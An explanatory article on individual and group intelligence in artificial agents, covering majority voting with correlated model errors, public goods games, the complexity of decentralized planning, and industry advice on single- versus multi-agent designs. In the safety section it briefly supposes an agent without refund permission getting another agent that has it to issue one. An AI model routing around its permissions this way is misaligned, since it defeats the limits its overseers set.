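# Individual and group intelligence in artificial agents, and whether to build the individual first

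## What is meant by individual and group intelligence

In the study of artificial agents, individual intelligence is what one agent can do on its own, and group intelligence is what several agents produce together. Engineers measure individual intelligence by scoring a single agent on a task, but to measure group intelligence they have to run the agents together and score the group's result. A good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at the other, and people who build agents disagree about which level to work on first.

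### Agents, alone and in company

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. This definition is broad. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, places agents on a range from thermostats to companies. Researchers have never agreed on a narrower definition. Carl Hewitt, whose work on message-passing programs in the 1970s was one origin of the idea, remarked that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) reports his remark and sets four requirements for an agent. It must work without direct human intervention, respond in good time to changes around it, take the initiative in pursuing its goals, and be able to communicate with other agents.

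An agent is autonomous if it chooses its actions without step-by-step direction. For example, someone tells a delivery robot which office wants coffee, and the robot works out the route. Wooldridge's lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describe this as figuring out what the task requires "rather than constantly being told". An agent can be autonomous even when hundreds of others work around it.

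Agents whose actions affect one another form a society, whether or not they share a goal. Small societies are usually called *groups* or *teams*. Cars on a motorway form a society even though their destinations differ. Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, described a more deliberate society, a Carnegie Mellon University system that arranged campus visits. Some of its agents looked up the visitor's interests and rank and searched the personnel records for suitable hosts. Another asked the hosts' calendar agents who was free and when, then drew up a schedule and booked the rooms. Nwana judged that the system's value came from the agents working together and was greater than any one of them could have delivered. Coordination means arranging the actions of several agents so that they fit together. It takes time and computation, and some information is lost in the process.

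A largely solitary agent, by contrast, is designed to do its task alone. It may encounter other agents, but it treats them as part of its surroundings. Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, distinguished single-agent systems by the agent's lack of any model of others' goals or knowledge, even where other agents exist. *Agent Design Space* counts this as a reasonable simplification so long as the others will not change their behaviour in response to the agent. A self-driving car can handle much of its driving by treating the vehicle in front as a moving obstacle. But it cannot join the kind of convoy that the same textbook imagines, in which cars travel a centimetre apart to save fuel and road space, because that requires the other cars to cooperate.

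The number of agents can differ from the number of machines. Stone and Veloso count ten robots as one agent if a central process receives everything the robots sense and sends each robot its commands.

Much current work concerns language-model agents. A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers use token counts as a rough measure of how much computation a model has used. To turn the model into an agent, engineers run it in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and writes a request for one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the model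 finishes or reaches a set limit.

A model's context is the text it works from when it produces its next output. Two copies of one model with different contexts can therefore act as two agents, for example with one writing a program and the other checking it. They still share any blind spots from their training.

### Micro and macro questions

Long before language models, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, which deals with systems of several interacting programs, separated micro questions about the single agent from macro questions about the society of agents. Nwana credits the terms to Les Gasser, who wrote *Social conceptions of knowledge and action* (1991). *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides by Wooldridge, describes the micro question as how to design an agent that can act autonomously under time pressure, and the macro question as how to get a society of agents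 to cooperate effectively.

The field took up the macro questions first. In Nwana's history, the early work, from the late 1970s on, was about how agents should communicate, divide up a task and negotiate conflicts. Research into a wide variety of agent types became a distinct strand only from about 1990. By 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings had written a long survey of agents that deliberately left out the macro aspects and referred readers to other sources for them. So the distinction was partly a division of labour among researchers, which does not establish that the two problems are separate in the machines.

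The border between the micro and macro problems was never sharp, either. Nwana thought that game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, might belong nearer the micro end, presumably because it starts from the single player's decision. The slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* also word the macro problem differently from Wooldridge's other set. In them, "society design" means building agents that can cooperate and negotiate with others who may not share their goals. On that wording, a good part of the macro problem concerns the design of each agent.

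The distinction has nonetheless lasted. Casadei (2026), in *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, calls it a cornerstone of research on systems of many agents and describes the practical problem behind it. Designers usually specify how individual agents behave and interact, then have to find out what the group will do, mostly by trial and error in resource-intensive simulations. Two cases small enough to work out by hand show why the individual specification can be a poor guide to the group's behavior.

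### A majority vote

Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question and the group adopts the majority's answer. Each agent is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake gives no information about whether the others are mistaken too. The group is right whenever three, four or five of its members are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five, so the group's chance of being right is

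10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

By majority vote, five mediocre agents can be somewhat more accurate as a group than any one of them, even though no individual has improved. Twenty-five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would reach the right majority decision about 85% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, and *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives it in modern form. If voters are independent and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

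Voting instead makes the group less accurate than its members when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that the majority is right about 32% of the time, and each added pair of voters lowers that figure further.

All this depends on the votes being independent, which is hard to achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that voters who never communicate may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Such common causes make their errors correlated. At the extreme, if all five agents make the same errors, the group is right 60% of the time and four of the votes are redundant.

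Partial overlap does more damage than one might guess. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each voter as having a hidden score on every question, made up of one component that all voters share and another that is its own. A voter errs when its score falls below a threshold. Let α be each voter's accuracy and ρ the correlation between any two scores. As the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches

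Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For voters who are right 60% of the time, a correlation of only 0.1 caps the majority at about 79%, however many voters join. A correlation of 0.5 caps it at about 64%, hardly better than asking one of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gets to the same place from the variance of the share of correct votes. With independent voters that variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, whereas lasting positive correlation leaves a remainder that extra agents cannot remove.

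Different language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Counting only joint failures matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. The errors were correlated, and more strongly so between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between accurate models. Using more accurate models to improve a group's vote may therefore make their errors less independent, which would offset some of the gain.

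*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large the loss can be. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best single model. Fifteen independent voters who were each right only three-quarters of the time would score about 0.98. At least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. With fifteen attempts at each multiple-choice question, some of those correct answers will have been luck, but some models clearly knew answers that the majority vote got wrong.

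Even when voting works, five agents use roughly five times as much computation as one. To find out whether a team is worth using, researchers need to compare it with a single agent on a matched budget, meaning both may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens.

### A public goods game

The voters failed because they shared errors, not because their goals conflicted. In a public goods game, the problem comes from the agents' goals. Four agents hold 10 units each, and each decides whether to put its units into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including any who put in nothing. Each contributed unit becomes 1.6 units, so the group gains overall, but the contributor gets back only 0.4 units and loses 0.6.

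The table gives one agent's final holding, on the assumption that every agent contributes all its units or none.

| Other agents who contribute | If this agent contributes | If this agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |

Withholding leaves the agent 6 units better off in every row. If the agents play once, care only about their own holdings and cannot make a binding agreement, each does best by withholding, no matter what it expects the others to do. All four then finish with the 10 units they started with, although each would have had 16 if none had withheld.

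None of the four agents has made a mistake. If each were tested alone on which choice would leave it with the most, all four would get full marks. More skill at arithmetic or planning would not help, because their calculation is already correct. The result would change only if something else did, such as the agents giving weight to one another's holdings or the organiser allowing and enforcing agreements.

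The gap also affects alignment, the degree to which a system behaves as its designers and users intend. Suppose the four agents have four different owners, and each owner has asked for as many units as possible. Each agent follows its instructions faithfully, but each owner gets 6 fewer units than all four could have received.

### Which to build first

If ability and good conduct at one level do not determine what happens at the other, engineers with limited time have to decide whether to build the individual or the society first.

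One answer is to build capable, largely solitary agents first and coordinated societies of them later. This gets some support from *Agent Design Space*, where reasoning among other reasoners is judged much harder than reasoning alone. The opposite answer is to start with the society. Stone and Veloso cite a 1995 proposal by Kerstin Dautenhahn that the best route to intelligent machines might begin with "social" ones. Other researchers doubt that individual and society can be cleanly separated. *Agent Design Space* cites a version of this view from Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1986 that intelligence itself emerges from a society of unintelligent agents.

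## The case for building the individual agent first

The argument for starting with the individual goes roughly as follows. A society of agents can't exist until someone has built the agents. One agent is easier to build than several, because engineers can test it alone and trace its mistakes. Groups add problems that a lone agent never has, and those problems grow quickly with the size of the group. Much of what makes an agent a good colleague, such as planning well and working out what others know, is general ability that it needs anyway, so work on the individual remains useful when it joins a group. One agent is also easier to keep safe. Engineers should therefore make single agents capable and trustworthy before connecting them.

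Different groups make different parts of the case for building the individual agent first. Complexity theorists have proved results about the difficulty of planning for several agents, roboticists in the 1980s and 1990s tried to build complete artificial creatures, and companies that sell agents now advise their customers to start with one. The argument contains three claims that need different kinds of support. The first, that a society needs members, is a point of logic. The second, that one agent is easier to build and test, is a practical claim. The third, that one agent is easier to make safe, is a matter of prudence.

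### A society needs members

A group logically requires individual agents, but this settles very little about the order of work. The agents need not be capable, just as no ant in a colony has to be clever. They also need not be fully developed before they join a group. Most football players, for example, learn the game by playing in teams.

The claim does support the modest advice that agents should work at a basic level before anyone judges the group. An engineer who tests a group of badly broken agents will learn little about the group, because any failure could come from the members or from the way they work together. Showing that the members should be highly capable first requires the practical claim.

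### Why a group is harder to build

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) argues that adding tools to a single agent a few at a time keeps complexity manageable and makes the agent easier to evaluate and maintain. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why adding a second agent should make a system harder to manage than adding another tool would.

One reason to build the individual agent first is that the number of possible joint actions multiplies with each agent added. If each of five agents can choose among 10 actions, together they can act in 10⁵ = 100,000 ways, and a sixth agent makes it a million. If each agent's contribution is separate from the others', an engineer can find the best action for each agent in turn and compare only 50 options. But all 100,000 combinations matter when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do, as it does when five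 robots carry a table.

But a single robot with five joints, each of which can take ten positions, also has 100,000 combinations to deal with. Unlike a group, it doesn't have to get separate decision-makers to agree. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. One program steering both robots could pick either convention. Two separate programs may each have found that both conventions work and still pick different ones. If each chooses at random, they collide half the time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines when a problem with several agents is really a problem with one. It explains that treating the agents as a single decision-maker gives the right value for the best result, but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will select.

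Learning makes things worse when several agents learn at once. Many agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward and come to prefer the actions that brought the highest reward. This works well if an action brings the same reward today as it did yesterday. It can fail when two delivery robots share two corridors. The short corridor takes 2 minutes for one robot alone but 6 minutes each if both use it, and the long one takes 4 minutes either way. Both robots start in the long corridor, and each works out that the short one would take 2 minutes. Both switch, and both now need 6. Each then works out that the long corridor would take only 4, and both switch back.

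If the robots always revise their choices at the same moment, they will keep switching corridors together forever. If they took different corridors, one would be faster than when both use the long corridor, and the other would be no slower. Each robot judged the corridors correctly at first, but its estimate was out of date by the time it acted, because the other robot was learning too.

Garrido-Merchán points out that treating other agents as part of the surroundings is exact when their behaviour is fixed but breaks down when they are learning at the same time. A better learning rule does not solve this in general. Garrido-Merchán collects theorems about rules by which each agent adjusts without regard to the others' goals. Under the conditions of those theorems, no such rule can be relied on to settle, in every game, into an arrangement that no agent would want to leave.

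An engineer can avoid the trouble by training one robot while the other keeps to a fixed routine. Building the individual first does much the same thing on a larger scale, since nothing around an agent learns when it trains alone. But the agent will eventually have to cope with others that learn, and its training will not have prepared it for them.

Engineers also have to decide how much of a group's result to credit to each member. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, discuss systems in which each agent pursues a private score while the designer cares about a score for the whole. They report that giving every agent the full group score works for a small number of agents but does not scale to hundreds or thousands. In a group of a thousand, the score changes mostly because of what the other 999 agents did, so each agent has great trouble telling whether its own action helped.

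Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is the difference reward. It pays each agent the group's score minus what the group would have scored without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i).

Suppose three robots photograph sites on a planet, and the group's score, G, is the number of different sites in their pictures. Together they photograph four different sites, so G = 4.

| Robot | Sites it photographs | Group's score without it | Difference reward |
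|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under the full group score, all three robots would receive 4, and C's reward would not indicate that its picture was redundant. Under the difference reward, C receives 0. If C goes to site 5 instead, the group's score rises from 4 to 5 and C's reward rises from 0 to 1. Because the subtracted term does not depend on what C does, an agent that raises its own difference reward always raises the group's score by the same amount, provided the others do not change their actions.

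The proviso matters because C's move also raises B's reward from 0 to 1. B has done nothing new, but it is now the only robot at site 4. Before the move, B and C each had a reward of zero even though the group needed one of them there. If both had reacted by leaving, no robot would have photographed the site. The difference reward therefore gives each robot a much clearer signal but does not solve the problem of simultaneous learning. It also requires estimating what would have happened without the agent, which is easy when counting photographs but much harder when five agents have written a program together, each building on the others' code.

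A lone agent must still work out which of its many past actions deserve credit for a success, but it never has to separate the effects of its own actions from those of other agents.

### Private information and the cost of planning

Complexity theory gives the practical claim its most rigorous support. The standard model of planning, the Markov decision process, specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the world got there. The planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes total reward over a set number of steps. To compare the difficulty of such problems, theorists turn each into the yes-or-no question of whether any policy achieves at least a given total reward.

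*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classified the computational complexity of decision-making for one agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) did the same for two or more agents that share a goal but observe the world separately. The 2002 classification assumes that there are fewer steps than states.

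| Who acts, and what they see | Class | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | The time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | The memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, but the time may grow exponentially |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete | Even a machine that guessed the right plan could need exponential time to write it down and check it |

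"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. An exponential eventually grows much faster than any fixed power. For a problem of size 50, 50³ is 125,000, while 2⁵⁰ is about a thousand trillion.

The difficulty is also more certain for several agents with separate views than for one agent with partial sight. When Bernstein and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that PSPACE contains anything harder than P, so a fast method for the single agent remained conceivable. But theorists had proved that P and NEXP differ, so no method can solve every problem with several separate views in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). If EXP (exponential time without lucky guesses) is also smaller than NEXP, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

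The jump occurs because the agents cannot fully observe one another. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time they could spend pushing, so between messages each robot must act on what it alone has sensed. Each robot's policy is a rule that maps its own history of observations to an action.

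A single agent that sees only part of the world can condense its history into a list of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in, and then forget the history itself. Such a list is not enough for either of the two robots, because the best push for one depends on what the other is about to do, which depends on observations the first robot never had. The first robot would have to consider every history the second might have had, together with the second's rule for responding to each. A good rule for the second robot depends in the same way on the first's, so the planner has to choose both complete rules together, in advance.

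Even tiny problems have many such rules. If each robot can make one of two observations at each step and then take one of two actions, it can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories over three steps, and so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible rules. The two robots then have about 268 million possible pairs of rules, and a fourth step raises the number of pairs to more than a billion billion.

A large number of candidates does not prove that a problem is hard, since a clever method might skip most of them. Bernstein and colleagues proved hardness using a tiling puzzle. The puzzle specifies a square floor, some types of tile, and rules about which types may lie next to each other, and the goal is to determine whether the whole floor can be tiled within the rules. They turned this into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for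 its square, and the pair receives a penalty if the tiles break a rule, for example by clashing on neighbouring squares or by differing when both agents saw the same square.

An agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that fit, but two agents that see one square each can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both use the same correct tiling of the entire floor. Just 21 binary digits can specify a floor more than a million squares wide, so a task with a short description can require an extremely long plan.

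The 2002 paper extends the result to two agents whose combined observations would reveal the whole state. The problem is P-complete if a single agent has all of those observations, but NEXP-complete if they are divided between two. Because the two agents together have all the information, the difficulty comes entirely from how it is split.

These results strongly support the practical claim, but they concern the best possible plan in the worst possible case, and engineers usually want a good plan for an ordinary case. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* identifies classes of multi-agent problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P. It covers problems in which agents don't disturb each other's part of the world, make independent observations, or try to reach a definite goal. For some useful classes of goal-directed problems, it gives methods that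 find the best plan in polynomial time. Planning for cleaning robots on separate floors of a building should be easier than planning for robots lifting a piano together.

The top row of the table alone also makes the single agent's problem look too easy, because real agents hardly ever see the whole state of the world. When an agent sees only part of it, planning even for that one agent is a problem that nobody expects to solve quickly in every case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that such an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited preparation. Engineers still build useful single agents by accepting suboptimal plans. They can do the same for groups, though Bernstein and colleagues noted that the approximate methods of the time could guarantee at best a plan that no small adjustment would improve.

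Adding agents does not by itself cause the jump. If a team can share everything it observes instantly and freely, it is formally one large agent with many bodies, like Stone and Veloso's ten centrally controlled robots. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1982 algorithm by Hsu and Marcus that is tractable when the agents share state information at every step, even if it arrives one step late. They also cite a later method for agents that share only every K steps, but the number of states it must handle grows doubly exponentially with K, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

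Letting agents communicate is not enough to make the group's problem easier if they are penalized for sending messages. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied, presumably because penalized agents must also plan when to send messages and what to leave out, which is itself a hard problem. Redescribing the group as one agent doesn't help much either. Garrido-Merchán gives exact ways to do this, including one in which a fictitious coordinator makes the decisions for everyone. Another turns the group's problem into a single-agent problem with continuous states, but it requires full knowledge of how the world behaves and of what each agent will observe. It is therefore a planning tool, and an agent that is still learning about its world cannot use it without further assumptions.

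So the difficulty comes from decentralisation rather than from the number of agents. This gives engineers a good reason to pool information wherever they can. It gives less guidance where they cannot, as with spacecraft that are hours apart by radio, because no single agent could do the job. It also does not show that groups of agents should come later, since waiting will not by itself make the problem easier. Delay makes sense if solitary agents are useful in the meantime, or if abler individuals will make the group's problem easier to solve, and those who want to build the individual first usually believe both.

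### Is one agent easier to make safe?

The prudential claim starts from the fact that a single agent is easier to supervise. It leaves one record of its actions, so investigators know where to look when something goes wrong, and its operator can stop it with one command. Its tools are also easier to check. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, and how much money is at stake. For a single agent, an engineer has one list of tools to check. If there are several agents, the engineer must also consider what they can get each other to do, since an agent without permission to issue refunds might ask one that has it.

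The number of relationships to check also grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting groups of three or more, and testing each agent alone covers none of these relationships.

But this is awkward for anyone who wants to build a safe society from safe individuals. Tumer and Wolpert mention that two components, each considered safe, can cause a critical malfunction when they interact. If so, it is reasonable to be cautious about connecting agents, and unreasonable to expect that certifying each one separately will make the connection safe. The agents in the public goods game were all faithful to their owners, and the result was still poor.

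A solitary agent can also be dangerous, because it has no colleague who might catch its bad decisions. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment for this reason, even though this takes some coordination. The prudential claim is therefore most convincing when the agents have equal power, because one agent is easier to watch than five that each have the same permissions. It is much less convincing when the alternative to five limited agents is one agent that can do everything they can. Experiments on whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a group bear on this more directly than the argument from supervision.

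### Artificial animals and octopuses

Roboticists tried a form of individual-first building in the 1980s. Mainstream artificial intelligence then worked mostly on isolated, advanced skills such as chess and medical diagnosis, but a new movement wanted to build complete creatures with basic skills. Stewart Wilson coined the name "animat", short for artificial animal, and Rodney Brooks was one of the main originators of the approach. Maes surveyed it in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* in 1994. The typical robot could move about, find its way, collect objects and keep its battery charged. The designer started with a simple working system and added to it, so each stage produced a complete, working agent.

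The movement built whole agents mainly because doing so often made each part easier. An agent with sensors can look at the world when it needs to know something, so it has less need for a detailed internal model. An agent that learns can reuse old plans, so it has to plan less. If this is right, an engineer who develops planning, perception and learning separately may be solving harder problems than necessary.

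Maes applied the same reasoning against a strictly solitary agent. An agent can get help from other agents that have already solved similar problems, as well as from its surroundings. A robot can learn to cross an office without bumping into things by closely following someone who is walking through. Maes and Kozierok had built software assistants that learned tasks by watching and imitating their users. Maes also held that intelligent systems are typically part of a society. The artificial-animal programme is therefore a good precedent for building complete agents before sophisticated ones, but not for keeping them alone. Its agents were not especially capable either, so it provides little evidence about whether capable individuals later make good societies.

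The octopus is a better example of solitary intelligence. *Beyond the Octopus* (Adams and Burbeck, 2012) describes octopuses as highly intelligent animals that rapidly learn the complex properties of their world. They are also asocial, and everything an octopus has learned is lost when it dies. Humans collect far more complex information and share it with their families, communities and wider culture. Adams and Burbeck describe a ladder of intelligence, with several levels of reasoning and information sharing between octopuses and humans.

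The octopus shows that considerable intelligence can exist without a society, which some people who would build the society first doubt. But a ladder that classifies animals does not establish the order in which to build agents. Humans do not descend from octopuses, and our ancestors lived in groups long before they had anything like human intelligence. Our own line, at least, therefore provides no example of a clever solitary animal that later evolved a human kind of society.

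The octopus's main handicap, that its knowledge dies with it, is also less serious for software. An engineer can save what an agent has learned and copy it into a thousand others, without any of them having to teach or communicate. But copying doesn't determine which agent's knowledge to keep when two have learned different things, or combine the useful parts of both. Human societies do this through argument, imitation and teaching, among other ways, and a group of solitary software agents would still need some substitute.

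### Current engineering advice

Companies that build language-model agents have given the individual-first position its most direct recent support. OpenAI's guide generally recommends that developers "maximize a single agent's capabilities first". It says that customers usually do better by building up gradually than by starting with a complex design, and that one agent with tools is often enough. It suggests considering splitting the work among several agents when one keeps failing to follow complicated instructions or keeps choosing the wrong tool. The number of tools matters less than how much they overlap. Some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones, and clearer names and descriptions may be enough to fix this.

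"First" here refers only to the order of work within one project, so a company that follows the advice might add a second agent the following week. OpenAI was not proposing that researchers postpone work on societies of agents until individual agents are much more capable.

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, took a stronger line. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, its first principle is that agents should share the full record of their work instead of single messages. Yan explained the reasoning in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose a main agent has to produce a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, and it asks one helper for the background and another for the bird. Both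 helpers follow their instructions reasonably well, but the first makes a background that looks like a Mario game and the second makes a bird that belongs in a different game.

Giving both helpers the full history of the task reduces such mistakes but does not eliminate them. Every piece of work involves small, unstated decisions about style or structure, and two helpers working at the same time cannot see each other's decisions. Each therefore has a private history, as the box-pushing robots did. Yan recommends that the helpers work one after another, each with full knowledge of what came before. This makes them very nearly one agent and resembles the theoretical solution.

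Pooling the information this way has a limit that the theory of free communication leaves out. A language model can handle only so much context, and the record of a long task eventually exceeds it. A single agent that works for long enough therefore has a communication problem too, because it can't pass everything from its earlier work to its later work. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the record and keep the important details.

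In the same interview, Yan said that "it actually requires being very intelligent to be good at collaborating" with other people. A good engineer keeps track of what a colleague knows, has misunderstood and needs to hear. The interviewer, not Yan, concluded that smarter single agents would eventually make effective teams possible, which is close to the full individual-first position. That judgement is also based on experience with one kind of product, and the interview includes no measurements comparing one agent with a team.

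Cognition (2026) revised its position on 22 April, ten months after the essay, announcing that the landscape was different and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. In its summary of Yan's new essay, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", Cognition wrote that a narrower class of system works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means that several agents may read the code and give advice, but they do not make competing changes to it at the same time.

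ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the new designs. In one, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. In another, a manager agent divides a large task among child agents and combines their results. Cognition still regards loose networks of agents that negotiate with one another as mostly a distraction.

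The reviewer is somewhat at odds with the advice of 2025. It does not see the first agent's record, and Cognition believes that this is partly why it works. A model with a long context tends to overlook details, whereas the reviewer starts afresh and has to reason from the code. It can also question a bad instruction that the first agent obeyed. So a lack of information, which is only a disadvantage in the complexity results, can be useful when an agent's job is to check someone else's work. The theory assumes that agents make perfect use of whatever they observe, which language models do not. The bug counts do not show how many of the same bugs one agent would have found with the same extra computation. Finding that out requires comparisons on a matched budget.

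Another of Cognition's experiments supports the idea that collaboration needs able individuals. The company let SWE-1.5, a small and fast model, consult a more capable one whenever a task became difficult. ZenML reports that the results were disappointing because the small model was bad at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Pairing two of the strongest models worked better and improved results on tricky problems. Cognition now considers the weakness a training problem and intends to train future models for this kind of exchange, rather than simply wait for smarter ones.

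Other developers have been moving in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* lists several systems in which the leading companies already run many copies of a model on one problem. It predicts that the practice will spread, because longer tasks gain more from having parts done at the same time.

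## The case for starting with the society

Some researchers give two separate arguments for beginning with the society. One is that able individuals are products of social life, so an engineer who wants an able agent should raise it among other agents. The other is that a group's ability comes from how its members interact, so an engineer can build a swarm of simple agents. Evidence for either argument does little to support the other.

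### Why a lone learner might run out of things to learn

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, give the most detailed version of the argument from social origins. They start from the fact that learning systems improve with the amount and variety of their data. A model that learns from a fixed dataset can find only the relationships already in it. They argue, for example, that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted that light passing through two narrow openings makes a pattern of stripes.

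A reinforcement learner can still run into this limit, even though everything it does produces new data. In a small world that never changes, it soon settles on the actions that earn the most reward, repeats them and sees the same results again. In a very large world, the useful behaviours are so complicated that it would almost never find one by chance, so it gets no reward to guide it. A language model that trains naively on its own output does not escape the limit either, because it loses more of the rare cases with each round.

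Engineers can reward a lone agent for curiosity. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues object that exploring takes computation away from improving what the agent already does, and that the designer still has to choose the direction of exploration. Other agents might supply that direction. When one agent gets better at something, it changes the environment for the others, and their responses change the environment for the first agent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the hoped-for result compounding innovation, in which each advance creates the conditions for the next.

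Crowding is the simplest way this could happen. Suppose one field yields 12 units of food a day and another yields 6, and the agents in a field divide its yield equally. A lone agent learns to work the richer field and has no reason to visit the other. If six agents crowd into the richer field, each gets only 2 units. The first to move to the other field gets 6, so competition rewards exploration. A training method called Malthusian reinforcement learning uses this pressure by letting subpopulations of agents grow or shrink according to the rewards they earn.

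The pressure soon ends in this example. Once four agents work the richer field and two work the other, everyone gets 3 units and nobody gains by moving. Competition also often fails to produce arrangements that depend on cooperation. If all six agents could double both yields by digging a ditch together, hunger would not lead any of them to start digging alone.

An arms race can drive improvement for a long time. As cheetahs became faster, their prey came under pressure to become faster too, which put more pressure on the cheetahs. AI developers use the same effect in self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself. A beginner that played only grandmasters would lose every game and never receive a reward to learn from. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and the copy improves along with it. Each player therefore keeps facing challenges of roughly the right difficulty,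 which researchers call an autocurriculum. AlphaStar, a program that rivalled champions at the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against several distinct pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies.

Self-play is good evidence that competition can produce capable individuals, although agents that train only with copies of themselves may fail with unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence for building a society, because the developers wanted one strong player and no longer needed the opponents once they had it.

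Arms races also slow down. When one player's gain is the other's loss, fewer strategies are worth playing as skill increases. Each of the few that remain beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so players can cycle through them without meeting anything new. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore think that continuing innovation needs richer interactions, in which agents know each other as individuals. Agents that can recognise each other can return favours, which makes it worthwhile to cheat selectively, then to detect cheats, and then to evade detection. According to the social brain hypothesis, this kind of escalation helped to drive the evolution of intelligence.

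Agents that live together can also copy one another. Reinforcement learners readily learn to follow a better-informed agent through a maze. But copying only spreads skills that some agent already has. When discovering things is difficult or risky, agents that copy do better than agents that invent, so inventors become rare and eventually there is little worth copying.

Cumulative culture let human knowledge keep growing after brains had reached the largest size that bodies could support. Through language and teaching, people pass on skills accurately enough for each generation to add to them. They also spread knowledge among many people, so its growth was not limited by the size of one brain.

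Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that existing multi-agent algorithms fail to produce compounding innovation, and that each of these mechanisms has had only partial success in machines. They expect a system that combines them all to do better, which is a reasonable guess from biology, but they did not build one.

### Was intelligence always collective?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the bolder claim that intelligence has always been collective, and that every earlier leap in it came from a new kind of social unit rather than from better individual brains. They argue that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on knowledge they had not worked out themselves. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of that knowledge into institutions.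 A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

They infer that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems rather than from "a single colossal oracle", and that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them.

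These examples show that institutions can achieve things that none of their members understands, but they don't show that the members' abilities were unimportant. The accounts would have been useless without scribes who could write, count and follow rules, and a court needs someone able to judge. The link between group size and primate intelligence could also run in either direction, since cleverer animals may be able to live in larger groups.

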